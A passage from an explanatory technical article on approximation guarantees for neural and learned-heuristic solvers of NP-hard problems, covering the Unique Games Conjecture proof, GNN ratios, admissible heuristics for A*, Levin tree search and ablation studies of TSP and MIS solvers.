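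The reduction for the TSP with arbitrary distances, which Bruck and Goodman used for Hopfield networks, gives each missing edge a length greater than rn. For MIS, David Zuckerman (2006) proved the limit in the table in *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number*. Returning a single vertex achieves a factor of n. With a million vertices and ε = 0.1, the factor n^(1−ε) is about 250,000, so a useful worst-case ratio for MIS on general graphs is out of reach.

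None of these theorems prevents a network from doing far better on most instances, as the metric TSP networks of the earlier sections did.

### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

The vertex-cover and Max-Cut limits in the table date from October 2026. Until then, researchers had proved NP-hardness only for ratios below √2 ≈ 1.414 for vertex cover and above 16/17 ≈ 0.941 for Max-Cut. Hardness for the remaining ratios up to those limits depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

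In a unique game, a player gives each vertex of a graph one of k colours. Every edge has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. Max-Cut is the case with two colours and the rule that the ends must differ. If some colouring of a connected graph obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each of the k colours at one vertex, because that colour forces the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on. This method fails as soon as a few rules have to be broken, since nobody knows in advance which ones. According to the unique games conjecture, for all small positive ε and δ there is a number of colours k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some colouring obeys at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from games where no colouring obeys more than a share δ.

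On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture in a collection of 722 manuscripts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of its computer-science papers, describes the result as a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games for every ε and δ between 0 and 1/2. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who spent years on the conjecture and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The proof uses a new and very strange recursive code instead of the codes that specialists expected.

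The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof of the Unique Games conjecture, and Aaronson describes the Lean file as a certificate for that proof. A Lean check confirms that a theorem follows from the definitions in the file, but people still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. About 290 results in the release have Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The catalogue gives one Lean badge to the whole group of papers related to Unique Games, so the badge does not show which of the others Lean has checked.

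The corrections to the release do not affect the result. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. All three were in algebraic geometry, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports, and none had Lean code. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 14 more proofs that needed repairs and call this normal for research at this level.

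Older theorems turn the conjecture into limits on approximation. Khot and Oded Regev did this for vertex cover in 2003, and Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell did it for Max-Cut in 2004. The Max-Cut reduction replaces each vertex of the game with a cloud of 2ᵏ vertices, one for each string of k plus and minus signs. If a good colouring exists, splitting each cloud by the sign at the position of its colour cuts nearly (1 − cos θ)/2 of the edges. If no good colouring exists, no cut contains much more than θ/π of the edges. The same two quantities appear in Goemans and Williamson's rounding, and the reduction can use the worst angle, 134°. An algorithm with a ratio above 0.878 could then tell the two kinds of game apart.

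OpenAI also published proofs of both limits that do not use the conjecture. According to *OpenAI Math Collection*, these proofs start from established hardness results and hold even for unweighted graphs. They assume only P ≠ NP, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect them.

Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008 that if the conjecture is true, one kind of semidefinite program gives the best possible ratio for every maximum constraint satisfaction problem. In these problems, which include Max-Cut and Max-3-SAT, the aim is to satisfy as many small constraints as possible. Raghavendra's theorem now depends only on P ≠ NP, and it gives network designers a specific algorithm to aim for.

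### Ratios that follow from a network's design

Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019), in *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems*, proved the first approximation ratios for GNNs. They noticed that a GNN works like a distributed algorithm, in which computers at the vertices of a graph exchange messages with their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds. Theorems about such algorithms therefore apply to GNNs. On graphs where no vertex has more than Δ neighbours, some setting of the weights gives a ratio of 2 for vertex cover and Δ + 1 for the smallest dominating set, in which every vertex is either in the set or next to a member.

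They also proved that no GNN of this kind can guarantee better ratios, however it is trained. For example, in a ring of four vertices, a GNN can only select all the vertices or none. It has to select all four, because selecting none leaves every edge uncovered. Two opposite vertices would be enough, so the ratio is exactly 2.

Symmetry causes this limit, which would remain even if P = NP. Designers can remove it by giving each vertex extra information. Sato and co-authors proved better ratios for networks that receive a suitable colouring of the vertices as input, and later improved the ratios further with random numbers.

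All these ratios hold for some setting of the weights, which a designer could write by hand by following the distributed algorithm. Training starts from random weights and lowers an average loss, and no theorem ensures that it reaches weights with the proved ratio.

### OptGNN and the semidefinite program

Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2024), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, designed a GNN around Raghavendra's semidefinite program. For Max-Cut, a simple way to solve the relaxed problem is to start with random vectors and repeatedly push each one away from its neighbours:

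vᵢ ← normalise(vᵢ − η Σ vⱼ)

The sum runs over the neighbours of vertex i, η is a small step size, and "normalise" rescales the result to length 1. Each vertex uses only its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, which is exactly what a GNN layer does. Their network, OptGNN, replaces the fixed formula with a trained one:

vᵢ ← normalise(M · [vᵢ, Σ vⱼ])

Here [vᵢ, Σ vⱼ] is the two vectors joined end to end, and M is a table of weights that can differ from layer to layer. If M multiplies the first vector by 1 and the second by −η, the layer performs one step of the original method. Training can adjust M so that the network reaches good vectors in fewer steps on the training instances.

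Yau and colleagues proved that for every maximum constraint satisfaction problem, some setting of OptGNN's weights solves the semidefinite program to within an error ε. With suitable rounding, the network then achieves the best approximation ratio possible in polynomial time. Their claim of optimality assumed the Unique Games Conjecture, and the proof of that conjecture removes the condition.

The number of layers in the theorem grows polynomially, as Φ⁴/ε⁴, where Φ is the space needed to write down the instance. For Max-Cut with 1,000 edges, Φ is about 4,000. With ε = 0.1 and a hidden constant of 1, this gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ layers. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof does not cover a network with a few dozen layers. Yau and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by David Gamarnik that limits what GNNs with a constant number of layers can achieve on Max-Cut and vertex cover.

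A second theorem concerns the weights that minimise the average loss on the training instances. With enough instances from one distribution, that average is close to the true average for the distribution. The number needed grows as Φ⁶/ε⁴, which is about 4 × 10²⁵ instances in the same example. Like Balcan's bounds, this makes average performance predictable but does not guarantee a ratio for every instance. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum, and Yau and colleagues say that their analysis cannot explain why ordinary training works so well.

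Trained weights can still provide a guarantee for one instance at a time, because the inequality between θ/π and (1 − cos θ)/2 holds for every pair of vectors, regardless of the weights that produced them. If the network's vectors for a graph have a relaxed value of 950, slicing them with a random plane cuts at least 834 edges on average.

The user also needs an upper bound on the largest cut, and OptGNN's vectors can supply one. A standard bound for Max-Cut works as follows. Let A be the table with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. Choose any number dᵢ for each vertex and add these numbers along the diagonal of A. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the result, which is the smallest value that multiplying the table on both sides by a vector of length 1 can give. On a graph with n vertices and m edges, every cut then has at most

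m/2 + (Σ dᵢ − nλ)/4

edges. Any choice of dᵢ gives a true bound, and good vectors suggest a good choice, namely the length of the sum of the neighbours' vectors. In the ring of five with neighbours 144° apart, this length is 1.618 for every vertex and λ is 0. The bound is 2.5 + 5 × 1.618/4 ≈ 4.52, the same as the relaxed maximum. Poor vectors would give a weaker bound but never a false one. If the upper bound for the larger graph above were 1,000, the user would know that the average cut has at least 83% of the edges in the largest one. This is a lower bound on quality of the kind that the tour-building networks could not provide.

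### When a low loss guarantees a solution

Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, used the loss itself as the guarantee. Their network outputs a probability for each vertex. The loss is the average cost of a set drawn with these probabilities, plus a penalty β times the probability that the set is invalid, meaning it breaks the rules of the problem. Suppose costs are never negative, β is 100 and the loss on some instance is 12. If every set were invalid or cost more than 12, the loss would be above 12, so at least one valid set costs 12 or less. A set drawn with the network's probabilities also has at least a 50% chance of being valid and costing no more than 24.

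The method of conditional expectations deterministically finds a set at least as good as the average. It goes through the vertices one at a time and sets each vertex's probability to 0 or 1, whichever gives the lower loss. The current loss is a weighted average of the losses from those two choices, so the lower one cannot exceed it.

The MIS loss from the section on direct networks illustrates this. With β = 1 it is −Σ pᵢ + Σ pᵢpⱼ, where the second sum runs over the edges. If each vertex joins a set independently with probability pᵢ, the loss is the expected number of edges inside the set minus the expected number of vertices in it. Suppose a network gives the vertices of a five-vertex ring the scores 0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, in order. The scores add up to 2.1 and the products along the edges to 0.68, so the loss is −1.42.

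Adding vertex i completely instead of leaving it out changes the loss by the sum of its two neighbours' current scores minus 1. If this change is negative, the vertex joins the set.

| Vertex | Change from adding it | Decision | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.6 | Add | −1.54 |
| 2 | −1 + 1 + 0.6 = 0.6 | Leave out | −1.66 |
| 3 | −1 + 0 + 0.3 = −0.7 | Add | −1.94 |
| 4 | −1 + 1 + 0.2 = 0.2 | Leave out | −2.00 |
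| 5 | −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 | Leave out | −2.00 |

The result is vertices 1 and 3, a largest independent set. The original loss already guaranteed an independent set of two, because the final loss is a whole number no higher than −1.42 and so is at most −2. If the final set had contained neighbours, the solver could have removed one end of each edge inside it. The loss adds one for every such edge, so at least two vertices would still have remained.

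The guarantee applies to a single instance after the network has run, and it holds for any weights. It covers only the size of the solution, and the optimum may be much larger. Once the solver has returned a set, the user can simply count its vertices, so the guarantee is mainly useful during training. A lower loss always means a better guaranteed solution, and rounding cannot undo the improvement. However, no theorem ensures that a trained network reaches a low loss on a new instance.

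A fallback can fill part of that gap. In a graph with n vertices and an average of d ≥ 1 neighbours per vertex, giving every vertex the score 1/d achieves a loss of −n/(2d) without a network. If the network's loss is higher, the solver can use these uniform scores instead. With this fallback, the solver returns at least n/(2d) vertices on every graph, whatever training found. For example, it returns at least 50 when n is 1,000 and d is 10. This guarantee is far from a constant ratio because the bound is tiny when the graph has many edges. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time solver can guarantee a constant ratio on every graph.

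### Networks that learn a primal-dual algorithm

Lower bounds on the optimal value can also guide the construction of a solution. In weighted vertex cover, each vertex has a weight, and the aim is to find a cover with the smallest total weight. A primal-dual algorithm assigns each edge a nonnegative value, and the values of the edges at a vertex may not add up to more than the vertex's weight. The algorithm raises these values until every edge has at least one endpoint that has reached this limit. The vertices that have reached their limits form the cover.

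Any vertex cover weighs at least as much as the sum of the values the algorithm assigns to the edges, because each edge has an endpoint in the cover and the values of the edges at a vertex never add up to more than its weight. The algorithm's cover weighs at most twice that sum, since each edge's value counts towards at most two vertices, so the approximation ratio is 2.

The path a, b, c, d, with vertex weights 2, 3, 4 and 1, needs only one round. Each vertex divides its weight equally among its edges, and each edge gets a value equal to the smaller of the two shares at its ends. The share is 2 at a and 1.5 at b, so edge ab gets 1.5. Edge bc also gets 1.5, and cd gets 1. At both b and d, the edge values add up to the vertex's weight, and these two vertices cover all three edges with a total weight of 4. The edge values also add up to 4, so this cover is optimal. Larger graphs usually need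 several rounds, and the cover's weight may differ from the sum of the edge values.

Each round consists of messages between vertices and edges, which suits a GNN. He and Vitercik (2025), in *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built such a network for vertex cover and two related covering problems. One part of the graph it works on represents the primal variables, which are the choices in the solution, and the other represents the dual variables. They trained the network to imitate the algorithm's intermediate steps and also trained it on optimal solutions of small instances. In their tests, it found better solutions than the algorithm, including on graphs larger than those in training.

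The guarantee of a ratio of 2 applies only to weights that reproduce the algorithm exactly. A trained network that finds better covers must depart from the algorithm on at least some instances, so the proof no longer applies to it. It may even leave an edge uncovered, which a repair step has to fix.

The payments can still certify individual answers. If the network's payments exceed some vertex's price, dividing them all by a large enough number makes them valid, and their total is then a lower bound on the cost of every cover. If valid payments total 100, a cover that costs 110 is at most 10% more expensive than the optimum. A user who needs a ratio of 2 on every instance can also run the original algorithm, which adds little time, and keep the cheaper cover.

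## Search steered by a learned heuristic

A search algorithm can undo a bad choice because it stores untried alternatives and can return to them, whereas a network that builds a tour one city at a time cannot. When a network guides the search, it only has to choose which alternative to try next. Some searches keep their guarantees however bad these choices are, but others can lose them if a single estimate is too high.

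### A* and admissible heuristics

Many NP-hard problems amount to finding the shortest path through a graph of states. In the TSP, for example, a state is a partial tour, each step adds one city, and the length of a step is the distance travelled. The graph is usually far too big to store, so the search generates states only as it reaches them.

A* (pronounced "A star"), an algorithm from 1968, gives every state s that it reaches the value

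f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to s, and h(s) is an estimate of the remaining cost from s to the goal. Researchers call this estimate a heuristic. A* keeps a list of waiting states, which at first contains only the start, and repeats three steps:

1. Take the waiting state with the lowest f.
2. If it is the goal, stop and return the path that led to it.
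3. Otherwise, add the states one step further on to the list. If this gives a cheaper path to a state that A* had already reached, keep the cheaper path and put the state back on the list.

A heuristic is admissible if h(s) never exceeds the true remaining cost, h*(s). For a partial tour, one admissible heuristic is the length of the shortest road network that connects the current city, the unvisited cities and the starting city. The rest of the tour also connects these cities, so it cannot be shorter than that network.

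With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a shortest path. Suppose the shortest path has length C* and A* is about to return a longer one, of length C. Some state s on a shortest path must still be in the queue, and A* has already found the shortest way to reach it. Then f(s) = g(s) + h(s) ≤ g(s) + h*(s) = C*. Since C* < C, A* would have removed s from the queue before the goal.

A single overestimate can break this argument. Suppose the step from the start S to state A costs 1 and the step from S to B costs 2. Reaching the goal costs another 3 from A but only 1 from B, so the best path goes through B and costs 3. A network estimates the remaining cost as 1 at A and 5 at B.

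1. A* reaches A and B. Their values are f(A) = 1 + 1 = 2 and f(B) = 2 + 5 = 7, so it takes A.
2. From A it reaches the goal at a cost of 4, which gives the goal the value 4 + 0 = 4.
3. Since 4 is less than 7, A* takes the goal and returns the path that costs 4.

The estimate at A was also wrong, but it did no harm because it was too low. Any estimate below 2 at B would have led to the right path. The search does not reveal the mistake, because A* stops before it expands B.

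### When estimates are too high by a known factor

If no estimate is more than w times the true remaining cost, for some w ≥ 1, A* is still guaranteed to return a path that costs at most w times the optimum. This is because the waiting state s in the proof then has f(s) ≤ g(s) + w·h*(s) ≤ w·C*. In the example, w is 5, so the guarantee allows a cost of up to 15, although A* found a path that costs 4.

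Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) proved a tighter bound in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**. The extra cost is at most the largest overestimate at any state on an optimal path, which in the example is 5 − 1 = 4. The factor w follows because no overestimate on that path can exceed (w − 1)·C\*.

If the designer knew w, they could divide every estimate by it to make the heuristic admissible again. A* would then usually be slower, because lower estimates make it process more states.

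Training does not reveal w, the worst ratio over all states, because training error is an average over the sampled states. The ordinary 3×3 Rubik's Cube has 4.33 × 10¹⁹ positions. If a network overestimates none of a million random positions, then by the 3/N rule its rate of overestimates is below three in a million, with 95% confidence. The network could still overestimate about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ positions, and the test does not limit how large those errors could be.

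Futuhi and Sturtevant also worked out how many training instances a learned heuristic needs. Their theorems bound the expected overestimate on new instances from the training distribution. For a heuristic with a separate value for each of n states, the error term shrinks as √(n/N) with N training instances, so training would need more instances than there are states. For a neural network, a quantity that depends mainly on width and depth replaces n. Both results concern averages, as Balcan's bounds do, and neither gives a w that holds for every state.

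Focal search, which Judea Pearl and Jin Kim published in 1982, achieves the ratio w however inaccurate the network is. It computes f with an admissible heuristic, so the lowest f on the waiting list never exceeds C*. The search may take any waiting state whose f is at most w times that lowest value, and a network can choose among them. When the search takes the goal, its path cost is at most w·C* even if the network chose at random, because bad choices only make the search slower.

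### How accurate an estimate can be

With perfect estimates and a suitable tie-breaking rule, A* follows an optimal path and generates only the immediate successors of the states on it. Pendurkar, Huang and colleagues (2022) use this fact in *The (Un)Scalability of Heuristic Approximators for NP-Hard Search Problems* to show that nearly perfect estimates are hard to compute.

The argument covers NP-hard problems in which the number of steps on an optimal path and the number of successors of each state are polynomial in the instance size, and every cost is a multiple of some fixed ε. In the sliding-tile puzzle, every move costs 1. If a polynomial-time network's estimate of the remaining cost were always off by less than half a move, rounding it to the nearest whole number would give the exact cost, and A* would solve every instance in polynomial time. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time network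 can be this accurate on all instances of all sizes.

The argument does not exclude networks with larger errors, but even small errors can make the search much longer. Pendurkar and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Malte Helmert and Gabriele Röger showing that, on several common planning problems, A* must process exponentially many states even if every estimate is only a small constant below the true value.

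Pendurkar and colleagues also measured how fast networks have to grow with instance size. They used the TSP, pancake sorting (ordering a stack by flipping its top part) and blocks world (rearranging stacks of blocks). For each instance size, they drew a million random states with their exact remaining costs and trained networks on 80% of these states. They looked for the smallest network whose average squared error on the training states fell below a fixed threshold.

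At first, the number of weights grew exponentially with the instance size. It levelled off at about 12 pancakes and 7 cities, just as the error on the test states began to rise. A stack of 12 pancakes has about 479 million possible orders, so hardly any test states had appeared in training, and the networks had probably memorised their examples. In blocks world, the growth was exponential throughout. Other thresholds and loss functions gave similar curves.

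This is weak evidence for exponential growth, because the instances were tiny and training may have missed smaller networks that would have worked. Pendurkar and colleagues write only that network sizes "might" scale exponentially.

### Training a network not to overestimate

DeepCubeA, a 2019 system, combined a learned heuristic with search to solve the Rubik's Cube, but its heuristic was not admissible. Futuhi and Sturtevant tried to train an admissible one. They started from a pattern database, a table that ignores part of the puzzle, such as the cube's edge pieces, and lists the exact number of moves needed to solve the rest from each position. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many moves, so the table is an admissible heuristic. The table for the eight corner pieces has 88,179,840 entries, and Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small networks to replace this table and others like it.

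Their network outputs a probability pₖ for each possible number of moves k. The usual loss is −log p(h*), where h* is the correct number. It depends only on the probability of the right answer, so an overestimate is no worse than an underestimate. Their new loss is

loss = −log Σ (k/h*)^β · pₖ − c · log p(h*)

where the sum runs over k from 1 to h*. Probability placed above the true value earns nothing, while probability below it earns partial credit. The designer chooses β, which sets how quickly the credit falls, and the small weight c.

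The table compares networks with compressed tables that use about the same amount of memory. Compression merges each group of entries into one and keeps the lowest value, which preserves admissibility. Among admissible heuristics, higher estimates generally guide the search better.

| Pieces covered | Heuristic | Average estimate | Share of entries overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | Network, usual loss | 8.76 | 0.2% |
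| 8 corners | Network, new loss | 8.76 | 0.00003% |
| 8 corners | Compressed table | 6.84 | 0 |
| 7 edges | Network, usual loss | 8.44 | 1.4% |
| 7 edges | Network, new loss | 7.45 | 0.002% |
| 7 edges | Compressed table | 6.83 | 0 |

A search guided by the corner network generated less than half as many states as one guided by the compressed table. Futuhi and Sturtevant describe this network as fully admissible, but the overestimation rate they list corresponds to about 26 entries. Each entry covers about 5 × 10¹¹ positions of the whole cube, so A* is not strictly guaranteed to find a shortest solution.

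Here, a program can correct the network's errors by comparing its output with every entry in the original table and storing the 26 exceptions in a short list. For the seven edges, the list would have about 10,000 items. But this method requires a complete table of correct values, and there are far too many possible 100-city TSP instances to make one.

### Levin tree search

A network can also steer a search without estimating costs. A policy assigns a probability to each possible next step, as the attention model does for the next city. The probability π of a state is the product of the probabilities of the steps that lead to it.

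A search that always expands the most probable state first may never reach a solution. Suppose one branch of the search tree is an endless chain in which every state has a single successor. If the first state on the chain has probability 1/2, so do all the others, and the search never reaches a solution with probability 1/4 on another branch. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues solved this problem in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) by always expanding the state with the lowest d/π, its depth divided by its probability. They named the method Levin tree search after Leonid Levin, whose 1973 universal search procedure they adapted.

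Levin tree search expands at most d/π states before it reaches a solution at depth d with probability π. Let c be d/π. Every state expanded before the solution has a ratio of depth to probability of at most c, so a branch whose last expanded state has probability p is at most c·p deep. The sum of the depths of all the branches counts every expanded state at least once, and it is at most c times the sum of the probabilities at the ends of the branches. Those probabilities add up to at most 1, because each state divides its probability among its successors.

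If the solution is 20 steps deep and the policy gives each correct step a probability of 0.9, the limit is 20/0.9²⁰, or about 165 states. At 0.5 per step, it is about 21 million. Whether a probability of 0.5 is useful depends on how many successors each state has. With two, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the limit is loose because the whole tree to that depth has only about 2 million states. With four, the tree has about 1.5 × 10¹² states, and a policy that gives the correct successor 0.5 avoids nearly all of the search.

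No other way of using the policy can do much better in general. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) cites a matching lower bound. For any policy, some sets of problems force every algorithm to expand on the order of d/π states in the worst case.

The user cannot predict from the limit how long the search will take, because the limit depends on the probability of a solution not yet found. That probability can be tiny even after training. If the policy gives each of 20 correct steps a probability of 0.9, the limit is 165. If it gives one of those steps a probability of one in a million instead, the limit rises to 148 million, and if it gives one a probability of zero, there is no limit. As a safeguard, Orseau and colleagues mix the network's policy with a uniform one. The limit for an equal mixture is at most twice the lower of the two separate limits.

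If P ≠ NP and the policy runs in polynomial time, d/π cannot stay polynomial on every solvable instance of an NP-hard problem, because the search would then solve the problem in polynomial time. The limit also does not guarantee a good solution. In the plain TSP, all complete tours have the same depth, so Levin tree search returns the one with the highest probability, which may be long. If an instance has no solution, the search has to go through the whole tree to establish that.

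Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. During training, their network solved about 65% of levels when it made a single attempt without search. With Levin tree search, it solved all 1,000 test levels, as did LAMA, a conventional planner. On 998 of those levels, Levin tree search expanded about 2.7 million states, compared with 3.1 million for LAMA, but it expanded another 3.9 million on the other two. Adding 1% uniform noise to the policy reduced its total for all 1,000 levels from 6.6 million to 5.0 million, still more than LAMA's 3.2 million. The noise helped on the hardest levels but slowed the search on easy ones.

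*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) reduces the exponentially large search needed to find deep solutions by also starting searches from intermediate states. If the method picks the state halfway along the 20-step path, two searches of about 10,000 states each can replace the single search of 21 million. The saving depends on a second rule, learned or hand-written, that picks good intermediate states.

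### Monte Carlo tree search and local search

Monte Carlo tree search, best known from Go programs, tries many continuations. It returns more often to steps that have led to good results, with a bonus for steps it has rarely tried. Orseau and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no upper bound on its search time that depends on the quality of the heuristic. If the only feedback comes at the end of a long sequence of steps, the method is no better than an unguided search until it finds a solution.

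In TSP research, the same name usually refers to a form of local search that goes back to *Generalize a Small Pre-trained Model to Arbitrarily Large TSP Instances* (2020). Local search starts from a complete tour and makes changes that shorten it. A k-opt move removes k edges and reconnects the pieces with k different edges. The swap that shortened the four-city tour from 60 km to 52 km was a 2-opt move.

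The learned version picks new edges with the help of a network's edge scores. It ranks the edge from city i to city j by

Wᵢⱼ/Ωᵢ + α · √(ln(M + 1)/(Qᵢⱼ + 1))

Wᵢⱼ is a weight that starts at 100 times the network's score for the edge, and Ωᵢ is the average weight of the edges at city i. M is the total number of choices the search has made so far, Qᵢⱼ is the number of times it has chosen this edge, and α is a constant. The second term favours edges the search has rarely tried. When a move shortens the tour, the weights of its new edges go up. When the search finds no further improvement, it restarts from a new tour. Every tour is valid, but the method gives no lower bound on the optimal tour length.

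### Replacing the network with random numbers

A good result from such a solver does not show whether the network or the search was responsible. Researchers test this with an ablation, removing or replacing one component and running the solver again.

One influential ablation tested a solver for MIS that Zhuwen Li, Qifeng Chen and Vladlen Koltun published in 2018. A GNN gives every vertex several alternative scores, since a graph can have many largest independent sets. The solver chooses one set of scores, adds vertices in order of score until it meets a conflict, and stores the partial solution. Later it picks a stored partial solution, rescores the remaining vertices and continues. It also uses conventional techniques, including local search and reduction rules that shrink the graph while keeping at least one optimal solution. For example, a vertex with exactly one neighbour can always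 join the set, because if an optimal set contains the neighbour, replacing the neighbour with this vertex keeps the set the same size.

In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, Böther and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the solver and found that random numbers could replace the network's scores. They concluded that the network had learned nothing meaningful about the structure of solutions and the good results came from the conventional techniques. They write that they contacted Li and his co-authors without success.

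Böther and colleagues found, however, that the network was responsible for the quality of the solutions in a different MIS solver, Learning What to Defer, which is trained by reinforcement learning. Their criticism therefore applies to one solver, although they also found that conventional solvers often reached similar quality faster.

### Replacing the network with a distance formula

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran a similar test on the guided local search for the TSP. They replaced the network's score for the edge from i to j with

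e^(−dᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ e^(−dᵢₖ/τ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance and the sum runs over all other cities k. This is the rule from the four-city example with an adjustable scale τ. They called it SoftDist and chose τ by running the complete solver on training instances. The networks, by contrast, learn from a substitute loss that ignores the search, which Xia and colleagues consider their main weakness.

With the standard search settings, SoftDist gave shorter tours than two of the four networks at 500, 1,000 and 10,000 cities. It also beat a third, UTSP, at 500 and 1,000 cities, the only sizes for which UTSP has results. Only DIFUSCO, the diffusion model, did better, and computing its scores took longer than the search. Xia and colleagues had to regenerate those scores and warn that the true gaps may be smaller than they measured.

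They then used other search settings and gave every edge nearly the same score. The gap for 500 cities was 1.06%, compared with 0.90% for DIFUSCO and 1.02% to 1.26% for the other networks. Even the best of these solvers did much worse than LKH-3. With equal time and the standard settings, LKH-3's gap was less than a tenth of theirs for 500 and 1,000 cities, and about a quarter to a third of theirs for 10,000.

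One group of search settings may suit some scores better than others, so *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) tuned the search separately for each source of scores. It also tested an even simpler source, which scores an edge by how often optimal tours link a city to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest and so on. More than 94% of the edges in optimal tours lead to one of a city's five nearest neighbours. The table gives average gaps from both studies, with the same search time for all sources. A dash marks a missing figure.

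| Source of the edge scores | 1,000 cities, standard search | 1,000 cities, tuned search | 10,000 cities, standard search | 10,000 cities, tuned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att-GCN, a network | 2.37% | 1.09% | 3.80% | 3.02% |
| DIMES, a network | 2.44% | 1.11% | 3.23% | 3.05% |
| DIFUSCO, a network | 1.18% | 0.53% | 2.77% | 2.36% |
| SoftDist | 2.20% | 0.80% | 3.13% | 2.94% |
| Nearest-neighbour ranks | – | 0.85% | – | 2.13% |
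| No information | 5.49% | 1.16% | – | 3.79% |

At 1,000 cities, tuning the search cut the gap by more than half for the three networks and SoftDist, and by almost four fifths when the search had no information. DIFUSCO still had a clear lead, so its network does help. At 10,000 cities, the neighbour ranks did best, and DIFUSCO's gap grew to 5.27% when its network had trained only on 500-city instances.

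The network contributes less when the search is stronger. In *HeatACO*, Lin, Mei and Zhang (2026) used an ant colony search, which builds many tours at random and makes the edges of short tours more likely in later rounds. They ran it with and without learned scores, and with and without 2-opt or 3-opt repair of each tour.

| Repair | 1,000 cities, no network | 1,000 cities, DIFUSCO scores | 10,000 cities, no network | 10,000 cities, DIFUSCO scores |
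|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73% | 1.07% | 38.32% | 9.20% |
| 2-opt | 0.42% | 0.20% | 1.19% | 1.49% |
| 3-opt | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.41% | 0.81% |

Without repair, the scores from every network Lin and colleagues tried improved the result on every instance. With 2-opt repair on 10,000 cities, all three available networks made the tours longer on all 16 instances. With 3-opt repair, each network did so on at least 14. Lin and colleagues argue that the scores still contain useful information at this size, but that the repair step finds the same structure from distances alone.

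Some developers of learned solvers now make related criticisms. Yiming Yang, who co-developed DIMES and DIFUSCO, also co-wrote *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which argues that much of the reported progress rests on small artificial benchmarks. *Unify ML4TSP* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyses learning and search as separate parts of a TSP solver, which makes it easier to see where an improvement comes from.

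### From edge scores to a tour with a proved limit

Eliáš, Grandoni and colleagues (2026) describe the dilemma behind these ablations in *TSP with Predictions*. Greedy decoding relies heavily on the network but gives poor tours. A stronger search finds good tours but doesn't need the network to do so. They propose a fast decoder with a guarantee that improves with the network's accuracy.

The decoder is a variant of Christofides' algorithm. It randomly selects each edge with the probability the neural network assigns to it, then counts the selected edges as having zero length when it builds the shortest tree connecting all the cities. The other two steps, pairing cities and taking shortcuts, are unchanged and use the real distances. The decoder takes about n³ operations for n cities.

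The neural network's error on an edge is the difference between the edge's score and its correct value, which is 1 if the edge is in the optimal tour and 0 otherwise. Let η be the sum of these errors, each multiplied by the edge's length. For the metric TSP, the expected length of the tour is at most the optimum plus 2η, because the road network is at most η longer than the part of the optimal tour it contains, and the pairing is at most η longer than the rest of the optimal tour.

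This limit beats Christofides' ratio of 1.5 only if η is below a quarter of the optimal length, which requires a very confident network. Suppose the scores at each city add up to 2, as they would in a tour, and each edge of the optimal tour has a score of 0.8. The missing 0.2 per edge contributes 20% of the optimal length to η. That missing score goes to wrong edges instead, which adds another 20% if they are about as long as the correct ones. The guaranteed ratio is then 1.8. A ratio below 1.5 would require scores above about 0.88 on the correct edges.

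The user cannot calculate η without knowing the optimal tour, so this guarantee, like d/π, cannot certify the result on a particular instance. As with vertex cover, the user can also run the classical algorithm and keep the shorter tour, which is then at most 1.5 times the optimal length.

The next table shows which of the five guarantees each method offers, for problems with finitely many states and positive costs.

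| Method | Feasible answer | Ratio to the optimum | Proof of optimality | Polynomial running time | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* with an admissible heuristic | Yes | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A* with estimates at most w times the truth | Yes | w | No | No | Yes |
| A* with an unchecked network | Yes | None known | No | No | Yes |
| Focal search with a network and an admissible heuristic | Yes | w | No, unless w = 1 | No | Yes |
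| Levin tree search | Yes | None | No | No, but at most d/π states | Yes, if no step has probability zero |
| Learned tree search for MIS with a time limit | Yes | None | No | The user stops it | Trivial, since a single vertex is a solution |
| Guided local search for the TSP | Yes | None | No | The user stops it | Trivial, since every ordering is a tour |
| The decoder of Eliáš and colleagues for the metric TSP | Yes | Expected length at most the optimum plus 2η, with η unknown | No | Yes | Trivial, since every ordering is a tour |

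## Learned parts inside solvers that keep their guarantees

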